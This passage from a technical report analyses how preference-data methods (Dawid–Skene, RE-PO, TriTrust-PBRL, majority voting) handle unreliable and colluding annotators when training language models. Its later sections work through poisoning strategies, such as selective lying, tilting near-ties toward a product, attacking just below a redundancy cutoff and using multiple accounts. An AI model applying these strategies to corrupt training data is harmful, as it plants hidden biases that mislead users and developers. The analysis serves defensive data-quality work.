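4. Return to step 2, and stop when the likelihood no longer improves.

In an invented example, an annotator labels ten comparisons, each with a gap of 2, and agrees with the current scores on eight. Starting from 0.8, the update gives β_s = 0.72. If the two disagreements had been on comparisons with a gap of only 0.2, it would give 1.17, because mistakes on near-ties are poor evidence of carelessness. (The update doesn't enforce the upper limit of 1, and a mild penalty omitted from the formula lowers both values slightly.) A model with one fixed accuracy would estimate 80% in both cases. An annotator who agreed on only two of the ten, all with a gap of 2, would get −0.72, and the next score update would count each of their labels as evidence for the response they rejected.

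Reversing every score and every β_s leaves the likelihood unchanged, the same ambiguity as in Dawid–Skene. Starting every annotator at 0.8 builds in the assumption that most are honest.

The paper proves that each maximisation step ends close to the best available solution, but real data rarely meet the proof's conditions, so the experiments are better evidence of how well the method works in practice. The proof requires all scores to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a range in which even a perfect annotator is right at most 55% of the time. It also requires the number of labels to grow with the number of annotators times the number of items. That product is 37 million in the larger of the paper's two real datasets, which has only 250,249 labels.

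In that dataset, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. The scores below are the percentage of item pairs that each method put in the right order.

| Method | Faces | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Modeling reliability made almost no difference on the face dataset, whose creators had already removed workers who failed gold comparisons. BoRaEM's clearest advantage there was speed. It took about 7 seconds, compared with 138 for Crowd-BT.

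Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers to both datasets, up to 80% of the original number of workers, or 44.4% of the enlarged pool. In three separate tests, the spammers chose at random, always picked the same side, or gave inverted answers, and a fourth test mixed all three types. Each spammer labeled about as many comparisons as a real worker. On the faces dataset, BoRaEM and two similar models degraded least as the share of spammers rose, with Crowd-BT slightly behind, while plain Bradley–Terry got much worse. The spammers who gave inverted answers did so on every comparison, which made them the easiest kind of adversary for these models to recognise.

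Estimating reliability can also reduce accuracy. In simulations with 100 items, 500 workers and no adversaries, plain Bradley–Terry was more accurate when labels were scarce. The smallest test had 2,000 labels, or four per worker, which is far too few to estimate anyone's reliability. The annotators in the running example have 600 labels each, easily enough to avoid this problem.

Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons, so many people's labels contributed to its score, but a response in preference data usually appears in only one comparison. If every response had its own free score, BoRaEM could fit any single label by adjusting two scores that no other comparison constrains. The scores therefore have to come from a model that generalizes across responses.

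### RE-PO

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model itself for this. They keep Crowd-BT's mixture but replace the item scores with the DPO margin, so that p_i is the probability the current model gives to label i's recorded winner. If annotator k has reliability η_k, the probability that the label is correct is

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}$$

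Training then uses w_i as a soft label, with the same loss as for an aggregated probability. Each annotator's reliability is the average of w_i over their labels. In practice, RE-PO starts each reliability at 0.9 and updates it as a moving average after each small batch.

If the model gives the recorded winner a 20% chance and the annotator's reliability is 0.9, w_i is 0.69 and training still mostly follows the label. If the reliability is 0.6, w_i is 0.27 and training mostly favors the other response. Training mostly follows the label whenever p_i + η_k > 1.

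Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, whose training data came from 227 annotators. They scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges how often a system's answers beat reference answers. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favor long answers, rose from 36.7% with plain DPO to 41.1% with RE-PO for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

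It's unclear how much of this came from knowing who gave each label. On another dataset with no annotator identities, Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one person, and the gains over DPO were at least as large for Mistral (7.0 points) and only slightly smaller for Llama (3.3). Giving less trust to individual labels that are improbable under the model may account for most of the benefit. The results also depended on tuning, as changing the starting reliability or the speed of the moving average cut Mistral's 7.0-point gain to between 1.6 and 4.9 points.

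In a controlled test with random errors added to copies of a dataset, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. The supporting proof assumes a model whose probabilities already match the true preferences. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could be confident in wrong labels, and RE-PO might then fail to clean the data.

### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a source

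*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies the Boltzmann-rational formula to a neural reward model. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a trust value for each annotator by gradient descent. The method uses an annotator's labels as given if the trust value is positive, ignores them if it is near zero, and inverts them if it is negative. All annotators start with equal trust and every reward gap starts at zero, so all labels count equally in the first training step. The majority therefore sets the direction of the reward, and trust then rises for annotators who agree with that reward and falls for those who don't.

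This works only if reliable annotators outnumber adversaries. In simulations, training found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one adversary, but never with one reliable annotator and three adversaries. A sweep over every mix of ten annotators showed that the boundary was at equal numbers of each. When the reward model began with large random gaps, training with the three-to-one majority succeeded in only 36% of runs, because the first updates followed whichever annotators agreed with the random ranking.

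Hosseini and colleagues also trained simulated robots on preferences between pairs of movements. Each annotator labeled a separate set of pairs, so no two judged the same one. On a robot-arm task with one adversary among four annotators, a standard method that weights all labels equally had a success rate near zero, while TriTrust-PBRL reached about 85%. An adversary who lied consistently was often more useful than an annotator who guessed. In one simulated walking task with 500 labels, training on labels from two reliable annotators, two guessers and an adversary gave a score of 533, compared with 263 when a third guesser replaced the adversary.

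Inversion works only when the adversary lies consistently, though. When the adversary lied only a quarter or half of the time, its trust settled near zero or slightly above, and the method still counted some of its false labels as true. A colluder in the running example lies on about 125 of 600 labels, or 21%, which is close to the lower of those two rates.

### Checking annotators without repeating comparisons

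Suppose 20 annotators each compare correct and incorrect solutions to a different set of arithmetic problems, and 19 of them prefer the correct solutions. A reward model can learn from those 19 that correct arithmetic is better and predict what the 20th annotator should have chosen. The 20th annotator then looks unreliable, even though nobody else labeled the same comparisons.

A developer therefore doesn't need to buy repeat labels to find out who is careless. In the running example, the 475 comparisons that nobody else labeled gave Dawid–Skene no information about an annotator's accuracy, whereas a shared reward model can use all of them. If the score gaps were known exactly, 475 labels at a gap of 2.20 would give a standard error of about 0.07 for a good annotator's β_s. At a gap of 0.41 it would be 0.23, because each near-tie provides only an eleventh as much information about the person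 labeling it. Both figures are calculated, and errors in the estimated gaps would increase them.

Even a crude prediction of which response is better can help estimate reliability. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing chatbot users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. The method ignores the text and counts how often each user picks the stronger model's response, since someone clicking at random will pick it half the time. In one simulated setting, with 400 users and 50 labels each, the stronger model's response was better 74% of the time. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate over its starting point from 60% to 64%. When both responses came from the same model, the counts couldn't distinguish attentive users from random clickers, and the win rate stayed at 59%.

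All of this relies on similar comparisons with mostly honest labels, which an isolated comparison lacks. Suppose only one comparison has responses that differ in some feature, such as whether they comply with an unusual kind of request. The reward for that feature then depends on a single label. Before training, the model gives each response a 50% chance of winning, so RE-PO's confidence in the label equals the annotator's reliability, say 0.9. Once training on the label raises the recorded winner's chance to 90%, the confidence rises to 0.99, although there is no new evidence that the label is correct. This happens even if the label is false. Using a model that hasn't trained on that comparison would stop the confidence from rising, but it couldn't show that the label was false.

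Exact repeats are therefore most useful on comparisons that are isolated and influential. The factor vᵀM⁻¹v from D-optimal design is large for these comparisons and can help find them. A high-influence comparison needs repeats less when there are hundreds of similar comparisons. If all 5,000 high-influence comparisons in the running example closely resembled one another, colluders would supply only about a tenth of the labels in the cluster, and the honest labels would contradict them even with one label per comparison.

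Some overlap between annotators also helps in estimating their reliability. If no one else labels any of an annotator's comparisons, an honest person with one set of tastes looks the same as a liar with the opposite tastes. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data determine rewards and trust, apart from an overall scale and sign. Their proof requires annotators to be linked through shared comparisons and items to be linked through comparisons. The second condition fails when every prompt has its own two responses. The estimates then depend on how well the reward model generalises, which no theorem in the paper covers.

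A developer who buys repeated labels can combine both kinds of evidence. RE-PO calculates a separate confidence for each label, even when several people labeled the same comparison. A simple extension, which Cao and colleagues don't test, would use the model's prediction as the starting odds in the weighted vote. Suppose a model that hasn't trained on the comparison gives the first response an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1. One annotator with accuracy 0.8 who picks the second response brings the odds to even. Three such annotators bring them to 1 to 16, so their labels can outweigh the prediction of a model that has generalised badly.

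### Is there a correct label to recover?

RE-PO assumes that every comparison has a "noise-free preference", the label a perfect annotator would give. The other methods assume a single set of scores that all annotators report with varying accuracy. But if people want different things, all of these methods will treat some annotators with unusual tastes as unreliable.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how often this might happen. It counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs on which everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref's pairs met this definition, as did 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs before its developers discarded the samples with high disagreement. Under a stricter definition that required strong preferences on both sides, the figures were 11% and 15%.

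The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one cause, and the table leaves out causes below 10% in both datasets.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
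| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. It's hard to call either preference a mistake.

This is good evidence that label noise does not adequately explain disagreement, but the percentages are rough. The researchers inferred the causes from the text, and agreed only moderately when they did so independently. Two responses can differ in length even when the annotator chose between them for another reason. Some disagreements also involve mistakes, such as missing an error in a response, and extra labels would help with those.

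The problem for reliability estimates is worse than one would expect from the frequencies alone. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models scored divisive pairs much like pairs on which people agreed, and that the size of the gap between the two responses' scores was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing the two kinds of pair. An honest dissenter therefore looks like someone who got an easy comparison wrong, which is the kind of error that lowers β_s most. If the gap were near zero on divisive pairs, dissent would lower β_s only a little. With signed trust, a person who consistently prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones could even get a negative value, and the method would then count their labels as votes for the longer answers.

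One option is to keep the vote shares, so that a 3–2 split trains the model towards 60% instead of a certain winner. Zhang and colleagues went further and used the full distribution of votes to train a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. On MultiPref, it predicted individual annotators' preferences about as well as a standard model trained on majority labels (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at detecting divisive pairs, though still weak, scoring 0.615 against 0.458 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Training the standard model on every individual label didn't help. Using vote shares also gives a small group of colluders influence they wouldn't have under a majority vote, since one false label in five moves the share by 20 points even when the other four agree.

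Another reply is to model groups of annotators with different tastes, each with its own scores. Coyne argues that weighting by group may be appropriate when annotators supply evidence about a community's views or act as its representatives, and a minority has very different preferences. This conflicts with catching collusion, because a method that preserves a minority's shared view may also preserve the shared answers of 20 colluders. Counting correlated annotators as one vote, however, may give a real minority too little weight.

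The developer can also define the correct label as the response that most of some population would prefer. Cai and Li similarly interpret the probability that one response beats another as the proportion of people who prefer it. The redundancy calculations still apply, but honest accuracy now means the proportion of the population that agrees with the majority. If 60% of the population prefers the first response, a randomly chosen honest annotator gives the correct label 60% of the time, and the comparison is a near-tie even if everyone feels strongly about it. Coyne notes that majority rule is a common way to settle disagreements and is easier to accept when people vote on many questions and can win some of them. To estimate a community's standards, however, he recommends keeping the percentage rather than only the majority's choice.

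Under this definition, the annotators must be a fair sample of the population, and weighting them by how often they agree with one another makes the sample less fair. A developer could instead estimate reliability only from comparisons with a defensible answer, such as a correct calculation against an incorrect one, and give every annotator who does well enough on these an equal vote on matters of taste.

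## When can a colluding minority outvote the honest annotators?

If every annotator has an equal vote, colluders win a comparison whenever they supply more than half of its labels. In the running example, colluders make up only a tenth of the pool, but only the five people who label a comparison decide its verdict. *RDPP-TD* (2025), a study of systems that collect data from people's phones, notes that colluders can take over a task with just over half of the workers on it.

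Random assignment makes it unlikely that a colluding minority will outvote the honest annotators, and the chance can be calculated with basic probability. Figures without a named source were calculated for this report from the running example, not measured from real annotators.

### Three colluders in five

Suppose honest annotators never make mistakes. Each label on an attacked comparison is then false with probability α, and with an odd number of labels k, the colluders hold a majority with probability

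$$C_k(\alpha) = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\,\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{k-j}$$

| Colluder share | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 7 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.033 |
| 30% | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.126 |
| 40% | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 |

When the colluder share α is 10%, collecting five labels per comparison instead of one reduces the number of false verdicts among the 5,000 high-influence comparisons from about 500 to about 43. The exact figure is 38, because the formula ignores the fact that nobody labels the same comparison twice. Colluders need at least three of the five labels to win the vote, so for small α the probability of a false verdict is roughly proportional to α³. With five labels, the number of false verdicts falls to about 6 at a colluder share of 5%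 and rises to about 290 at 20%.

Coordination makes no difference to this calculation. A two-way comparison has only one wrong answer, so 20 strangers who each lied about the same comparisons would do as much damage as 20 conspirators. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed a lone saboteur, a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and sometimes chose the worst output on purpose and at other times chose at random. The contractor wasn't sure it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

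Coordination matters when colluders can compare notes before answering, because they can then choose to lie only on comparisons that at least three of them received. They still win the same 43 comparisons, but with about 131 false labels, or six or seven per colluder, instead of the 2,500 they would give by lying every time. A platform can make this harder by sending out a comparison's five requests at different times and allowing little time for each answer. The first colluder then has to answer before knowing whether two others will get the same comparison.

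### Adding honest mistakes

An honest annotator gives the wrong label with probability 1−p, so a label on an attacked comparison is false with probability

$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)(1-p)$$

Replacing α with q in the majority formula gives the chance of a false verdict. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.9, q is 0.19, and five labels give a false verdict 5.1% of the time, or on about 253 of the 5,000. Colluders hold a majority on only 43 of these. On another 99, two colluders win because at least one of the three honest annotators makes a mistake, and on 86, one colluder wins because at least two of the four honest annotators do. The remaining 25 have no colluders.

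With one label per comparison, these colluders would add 450 false verdicts to those that honest annotators cause by mistake. With five labels, they would add about 210. Redundancy therefore cuts their effect roughly in half when honest annotators are 90% accurate, and twelvefold when honest annotators are perfect.

Extra labels help only if a label is more likely to be right than wrong. That requires (1−α)p > ½, which means

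$$\alpha < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

| Honest accuracy p | Largest tolerable colluder share |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 0.55 | 0.09 |

When the colluding share α is at the limit, the majority has a 50% chance of being right, however many people vote. When α is above the limit, each additional pair of labels makes a wrong majority more likely. With α = 0.1, honest accuracy has to exceed 0.556 for the vote to favor the correct answer, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.22. On closer comparisons, honest annotators are still more likely to be right than wrong, but colluders and mistaken honest annotators together outnumber those who answer correctly.

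A developer can also start from an acceptable error rate. *Minority Reports* (2025), which studied image labeling, treats this as an optimization problem of finding the fewest repeats that keep the chance of a wrong majority below a threshold. If the threshold is 1% and α is 0.1, five labels are enough when honest annotators are perfect, but 11 are needed when p is 0.9. When p is 0.6, even labels from all 200 annotators in the running example would not be enough, because the majority would still be wrong about 11% of the time.

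### Majority voting can help colluders on near-ties

For α = 0.1, the next table separates the colluders' contribution from the total error. Their contribution is the error rate with colluders minus the rate if everyone were honest.

| Honest accuracy p | Total error, 1 label | Added by colluders | Total error, 5 labels | Added by colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.0% | 10.0 points | 0.9% | 0.9 points |
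| 0.9 | 19.0% | 9.0 points | 5.1% | 4.2 points |
| 0.8 | 28.0% | 8.0 points | 13.8% | 8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 37.0% | 7.0 points | 26.7% | 10.4 points |
| 0.6 | 46.0% | 6.0 points | 42.5% | 10.8 points |

When honest annotators' accuracy is above about 0.8, using five labels instead of one reduces the colluders' effect on the error rate. Below that, five labels increase the colluders' effect, even though total error still falls. At an honest accuracy of 0.6, for example, going from one label to five cuts the error from 40% to 31.7% if every annotator is honest, but only from 46% to 42.5% with colluders in the pool. The colluders cancel more than half of the gain from the extra labels.

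A colluding minority has more influence on close comparisons because majority voting exaggerates small leads. When labels are nearly evenly split, raising the chance of a false label by one percentage point raises the chance of a false five-label verdict by almost two. At p = 0.6, colluders raise the chance of a false label by six points and the chance of a false verdict by nearly 11. On a clear comparison, the honest annotators' lead is large enough that a similar shift has little effect on the verdict. Buying more labels doesn't fix the problem within any realistic budget. At p = 0.6, the colluders' effect on the chance of a false verdict keeps growing until each comparison has around 50 labels, when it reaches about 21 points.

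The harm depends on what the near-ties have in common. If two responses are almost equally good, one false verdict does little harm, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that language preferences typically have no "true label" anyway. But colluders could target near-ties that share a feature, such as one response recommending a particular product. Honest verdicts would favor the product about half the time and teach the model little about it. Tilting thousands of these verdicts toward the product could teach the model to recommend it. The flip-impact score doesn't exclude near-ties, since two equally good responses can have very different features.

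### Vote shares are steadier but still biased

A developer could avoid the exaggeration by training on the share of votes for each response instead of on which response won. The average share for the correct response is p if everyone is honest and (1−α)p with colluders, a drop of αp regardless of the number of annotators k.

More annotators make the share less variable. At p = 0.9 and α = 0.1, its standard deviation falls from 0.39 with one label to 0.18 with five and 0.04 with 100. But the share settles around 0.81 instead of 0.90. In Bradley–Terry terms, the model learns a score gap of 1.45 when the honest gap is 2.20. With α still at 0.1, the gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.16 at p = 0.6. At p = 0.55 it changes from 0.20 to −0.02, so the model scores the worse response slightly higher. The sign changes at the same limit as before, α = 1 − 1/(2p).

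On average, colluders shift a log-linear policy's DPO gradient by αpβ times the feature difference, whether a comparison has one label or five. With five, they have to submit five times as many false labels, which may make them easier to catch. The extra labels also reduce random variation, but training on many similar comparisons would have averaged that out anyway.

Colluders also add an error of αp when each comparison has one label, so the table above compares vote shares with majority votes. By this measure, vote shares limit colluders better than majority voting does when p is below about 0.8, but worse on clearer comparisons.

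### When the labels are not independent

All of these calculations assume that colluders are assigned to comparisons independently and that honest annotators make independent mistakes. Kohli's formula for the effective number of votes shows roughly how correlation changes the results. If any two votes on a comparison have correlation ρ, the average of k votes has 1 + (k−1)ρ times the variance of an average of k independent votes. The k votes are therefore worth k/(1 + (k−1)ρ) independent ones, and no number of votes can be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones.

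Colluders might turn up on the same comparisons because they work the same hours or log in together. In the table, ρ is the correlation between one annotator on a comparison being a colluder and another being one. The overall colluder share stays at 10%, each comparison has five labels, and honest annotators are perfect. (The calculation lets the colluder share vary between comparisons according to a beta distribution.)

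| ρ | Effective votes | False verdicts among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 43 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 94 |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 147 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 318 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 500 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice, doubles the number of false verdicts.

The result is much worse if annotators can choose their own tasks. The 20 colluders supply 12,000 labels in total, so by placing exactly three on each comparison they target, they could win 4,000 of the 5,000. If each person were limited to the average of 125 high-influence labels, the colluders could still win 833.

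Some platforms make people compete for work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a project whose workforce tripled, leaving contractors to compete for tasks. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* cites a researcher who found that Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A system that gives the next comparison to whoever is ready first collects the most labels from the fastest workers.

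α should be the colluders' share of the labels, not their share of the annotators. If 180 honest annotators each did as much work as Community Alignment's median annotator, and 20 colluders each did as much as its busiest annotator, the colluders would supply 52% of the labels.

Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, tested colluders who did even more work than that, adding simulated workers to four real datasets until they supplied half of all labels. Each simulated worker labeled every item, and all gave the same randomly chosen answer. Majority vote, Dawid–Skene and GLAD all became much less accurate. Giving less weight to labels from people who answered many items consistently improved accuracy, but it relied on the colluders having an unusual workload. This correction would do nothing in the running example, where everyone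 does the same amount of work.

### One person, many accounts

The scheme is supposed to send each high-influence comparison to five different people, but the software can only check that the five accounts are different. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as account holders in online groups where people trade accounts for AI training work. A man who said he managed a team of workers told them that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Another said he prepared ten false accounts for work every day. Buyers use borrowed identity documents and hide their location with residential proxies, which make a connection appear to come from an ordinary home.

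These are unverified claims from people in a market full of fraud. The reporters paid $100 for an account and never received it. The people they spoke to seemed to want higher wages, but the same methods would work for someone who wanted to corrupt a model.

Forty colluding accounts would be a negligible share of Outlier's more than 900,000 freelancers, but they would make up 20% of a project's pool of 200.

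### Shared instructions and shared assistants

Honest annotators can also make the same mistakes as each other. If the guidelines tell them to prefer detailed answers, many will choose a padded response over a better short one. On such comparisons, honest annotators may be right less than half the time, and asking more of them then makes a wrong majority verdict more likely.

Adding an AI judge to the vote doesn't avoid this if the judge follows the human annotators' guidelines. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, gave its AI judges nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators, but removed mentions of using language models and, for judges that couldn't browse, mentions of web search.

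Annotators may also use AI themselves. Two contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox that people had lost their jobs for it, and one said that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Reviewers look for signs such as very fast work or repetitive wording, though an annotator who only picks the better response leaves no wording to check. According to one internal document, reviewers should not use AI detection tools because the tools are unreliable.

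Suppose no annotator is dishonest about which response is better, but 40% of them copy the answers of the same assistant. The assistant and the remaining annotators are each right 90% of the time. Two randomly chosen annotators both copy the assistant 16% of the time, so ρ = 0.16 and five votes are equivalent to about 3.0 independent votes. The majority is wrong on 4.4% of comparisons, or about 220 of the 5,000, compared with 43 if everyone worked independently.

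The effective number of votes understates the damage here, because three independent votes would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. The formula describes the variance of an average, but the accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how the errors cluster. On 32% of comparisons, at least three of the five annotators copy the assistant, so its answer alone decides the result.

Using different assistants would probably help only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges of product data had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Five votes would therefore count as 1.6 effective votes within a family and 2.1 between families. Kohli found a smaller gap between within-family and between-family correlations, and his three most correlated pairs of models all came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the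 average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 data, which would limit a panel of any size to about two effective votes. Those correlations seem to be between the judges' scores, not their errors, so they probably overstate the problem, since accurate judges should give similar scores.

People working alone are more independent. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This implies correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between labels, which would make five labels worth 3.0 to 3.8 votes. He drew each item's labels independently from the answers of 100 people, so the correlation comes entirely from some items being harder than others, and his estimate can't show whether annotators copied one another.

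### Keeping colluders apart

Random assignment is the cheapest protection, but it works only if annotators can't choose their comparisons. Someone who can skip freely can wait for high-influence ones. If skipping raised the colluders' share of high-influence labels from 10% to 20%, they would win about 290 comparisons instead of 43. A developer therefore has to limit skipping, cap each person's workload, and use software that assigns comparisons without letting annotators browse them.

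Identity checks reduce α, and they help more when each comparison has more labels. Removing half of the colluders' labels cuts false verdicts by half on comparisons with one label, but by a factor of about seven on those with five. Checking documents at sign-up isn't enough, because AlgorithmWatch found account owners renting their verified accounts to other people for a share of the pay. Repeated face checks could reveal this, but they would reduce workers' privacy. The privacy group noyb has filed complaints in four European countries over Outlier's checks, which include identity documents and face videos. According to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the complaints say that the checks break European rules on biometric data, while Scale AI called the claims unfounded and said it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud.

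A developer can also divide the work among vendors, so that weak vetting at one company doesn't affect every label. Futurism reports that spammers overran Scale AI when it worked for Google. Suppose three vendors of equal size supply the annotators, no vendor provides more than two labels on any comparison, and all 20 colluders work for the same vendor. The colluders can never hold a majority, so the 43 false verdicts disappear if honest annotators make no mistakes. With p = 0.9, the number of false verdicts falls only from 253 to about 205, because two colluders still win when an honest annotator makes a mistake.

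This rule doesn't hinder colluders who are spread evenly across the vendors. Separate vendors may also draw on the same people. AlgorithmWatch found traders offering accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) describes an investigation that traced at least 30 data-work platforms supplying five large technology companies, and she calls the labor chain extremely opaque. A developer would need to compare identities or payment details across vendors to know that five labels came from five different people.

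### Moving to comparisons that only one person labels

Colluders can attack the comparisons that the developer leaves unprotected. In the running example, a false label on an ordinary comparison always stands, because nobody else labels it. On the high-influence comparisons, colluders who lie every time win only one verdict for every 58 false labels if honest annotators are perfect. A protected comparison would need 58 times the influence of an ordinary one to be the better target. If honest annotators are right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), it would need about 11 times.

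The most attractive targets are the comparisons just below the cutoff. Suppose influence is proportional to 1/√r, where r is a comparison's rank. With one label per comparison, colluders could tell 500 lies among the top 5,000. Once those comparisons have five labels each, 500 lies among the next 5,000 have 41% of the original effect, and 1,500 lies spread over ranks 5,001 to 20,000 have the full effect. Each colluder then lies on 75 of 600 labels, fewer than the 125 needed to attack every protected comparison they receive, and no second annotator contradicts those lies. As with the Trim-K bound, the remaining damage depends on the highest-influence comparisons left undefended.

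This assumes that colluders know roughly where the cutoff is. Hiding it may not help much. The developer could pick 5,000 comparisons at random from the top 20,000 and give each of them five labels, so that nobody could tell which ones had extra labels. But three quarters of the most influential comparisons would then have only one label. With the same influence curve and perfect honest annotators, an attack with 500 lies would be about a third stronger than under the fixed cutoff, and an attack with 1,500 lies would be only about 6% weaker.

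## Can colluders gain the trust of a model that estimates reliability?

Latent-truth models such as Dawid–Skene should give colluders less weight than a majority vote does. Sometimes this works so well that the colluders' labels help the developer. But the same models can give colluders more weight than honest annotators, depending on how accurate the honest annotators are and how often the colluders lie. The figures below for the five-person example and the running example are calculated, not measured.

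### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose the same five people label every comparison. Two of them collude and always give the wrong answer. The other three are honest, but the comparisons are hard, so each is right only 60% of the time, independently of the others. The colluders always agree with each other. An honest annotator agrees with a colluder only when wrong, which is 40% of the time. Two honest annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time.

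Two sets of accuracies produce exactly these agreement rates:

| | Colluders' accuracy | Honest annotators' accuracy | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| True solution | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Mirror image | 1 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

As with any Dawid–Skene solution, the labels alone aren't enough to distinguish the true solution from its mirror image. Under the usual assumption that annotators are better than chance on average, the developer chooses the mirror image here and records the colluders' answer on every comparison, so every label in the dataset is wrong. A majority vote would be right 21.6% of the time, when all three honest annotators are right. Starting the algorithm from the majority vote doesn't help, because the colluders agree with the majority more often (78%) than the honest annotators do (62%).

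If the honest annotators are 90% accurate, the averages become 0.54 for the true solution and 0.46 for its mirror image, so the same assumption leads to the true solution. Reversing the colluders' labels then recovers every correct label, even where all three honest annotators were wrong. A majority vote would be right only 72.9% of the time.

The switch happens at an honest accuracy of 5/6 (about 0.83), where the voting limit α = 1 − 1/(2p) equals 0.4. Under this assumption, estimating reliability doesn't increase the share of constant liars that a developer can tolerate, but it makes the result much better below the limit and much worse above it.

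A developer could instead choose the solution in which most annotators are better than chance, rather than the one with the higher average accuracy. Three of the five are better than chance in the true solution and only two in the mirror image, so this rule picks correctly even when the honest annotators are only 60% accurate. However, one person with two extra accounts could reverse the count. A gold comparison is safer because the colluders are never wrong in the mirror image, so a single wrong answer from them rules the mirror image out.

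### Lying only when it counts

Colluders can keep most of the model's trust by lying only on the labels they target. Suppose a colluder always lies on a targeted 5% of labels and is as accurate as everyone else, 90%, on the rest. The colluder's overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the log-odds weight falls only from 2.20 to 1.77.

The colluders in the running example would do something close to this if they compared assignments and lied only on comparisons that at least three of them had received. Each would tell six or seven lies among about 125 labels on repeated comparisons, or just over 5%. When three colluders face two honest annotators who are both right, the colluders' weights add up to 5.3 and the honest weights to 4.4, so the false answer still has the higher estimated probability, at 72%.

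Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that someone has checked the colluders' answers against the truth. Dawid–Skene checks them against a weighted consensus, and these colluders lie only where they can form the consensus. It therefore counts their lies as correct and the two honest annotators' correct answers as mistakes. All five weights stay near 2.2, so the false answer gets a probability of about 90%, and estimating reliability works no better against this attack than counting votes.

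The colluders' scores wouldn't look suspicious either. Over 125 comparisons, an honest annotator's score has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. Even if the developer knew all the correct answers, removing everyone who scored 85% or less would catch about half of the 20 colluders and also remove about eight honest people. Looking for suspicious pairs of annotators wouldn't work, because any two colluders lie on the same comparison less than once on average.

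Colluders who lie on every repeated comparison they receive, or 21% of their labels, are much easier to deal with.

| What the colluder does | Score | Voting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Never lies | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Lies on 5% of labels | 0.855 | 1.77 |
| Lies on all repeated comparisons, scored on all 600 labels | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Lies on all repeated comparisons, scored only on those | 0 | Strongly negative |

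At a weight of 0.91, three colluders no longer outweigh two honest annotators who are both right. They need a fourth, but only about two of the 5,000 comparisons are randomly assigned four colluders.

The last row is closer to the accuracy Dawid–Skene would estimate, because a colluder's 475 honest labels on unrepeated comparisons don't affect that estimate. If the estimates were perfect, the model would reverse the colluders' labels, and false verdicts would fall from about 253 under majority voting to the 25 on comparisons that no colluder labeled.

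Redundancy exposes colluders who lie often, but not those who tell only a few chosen lies. Reliability estimates can still help the developer by pushing colluders into the selective attack, which does less damage. Under majority voting, when honest annotators are 90% accurate, colluders who lie every time add about 210 false verdicts, while those who lie only with two partners add about 43.

### What happened in simulated attacks

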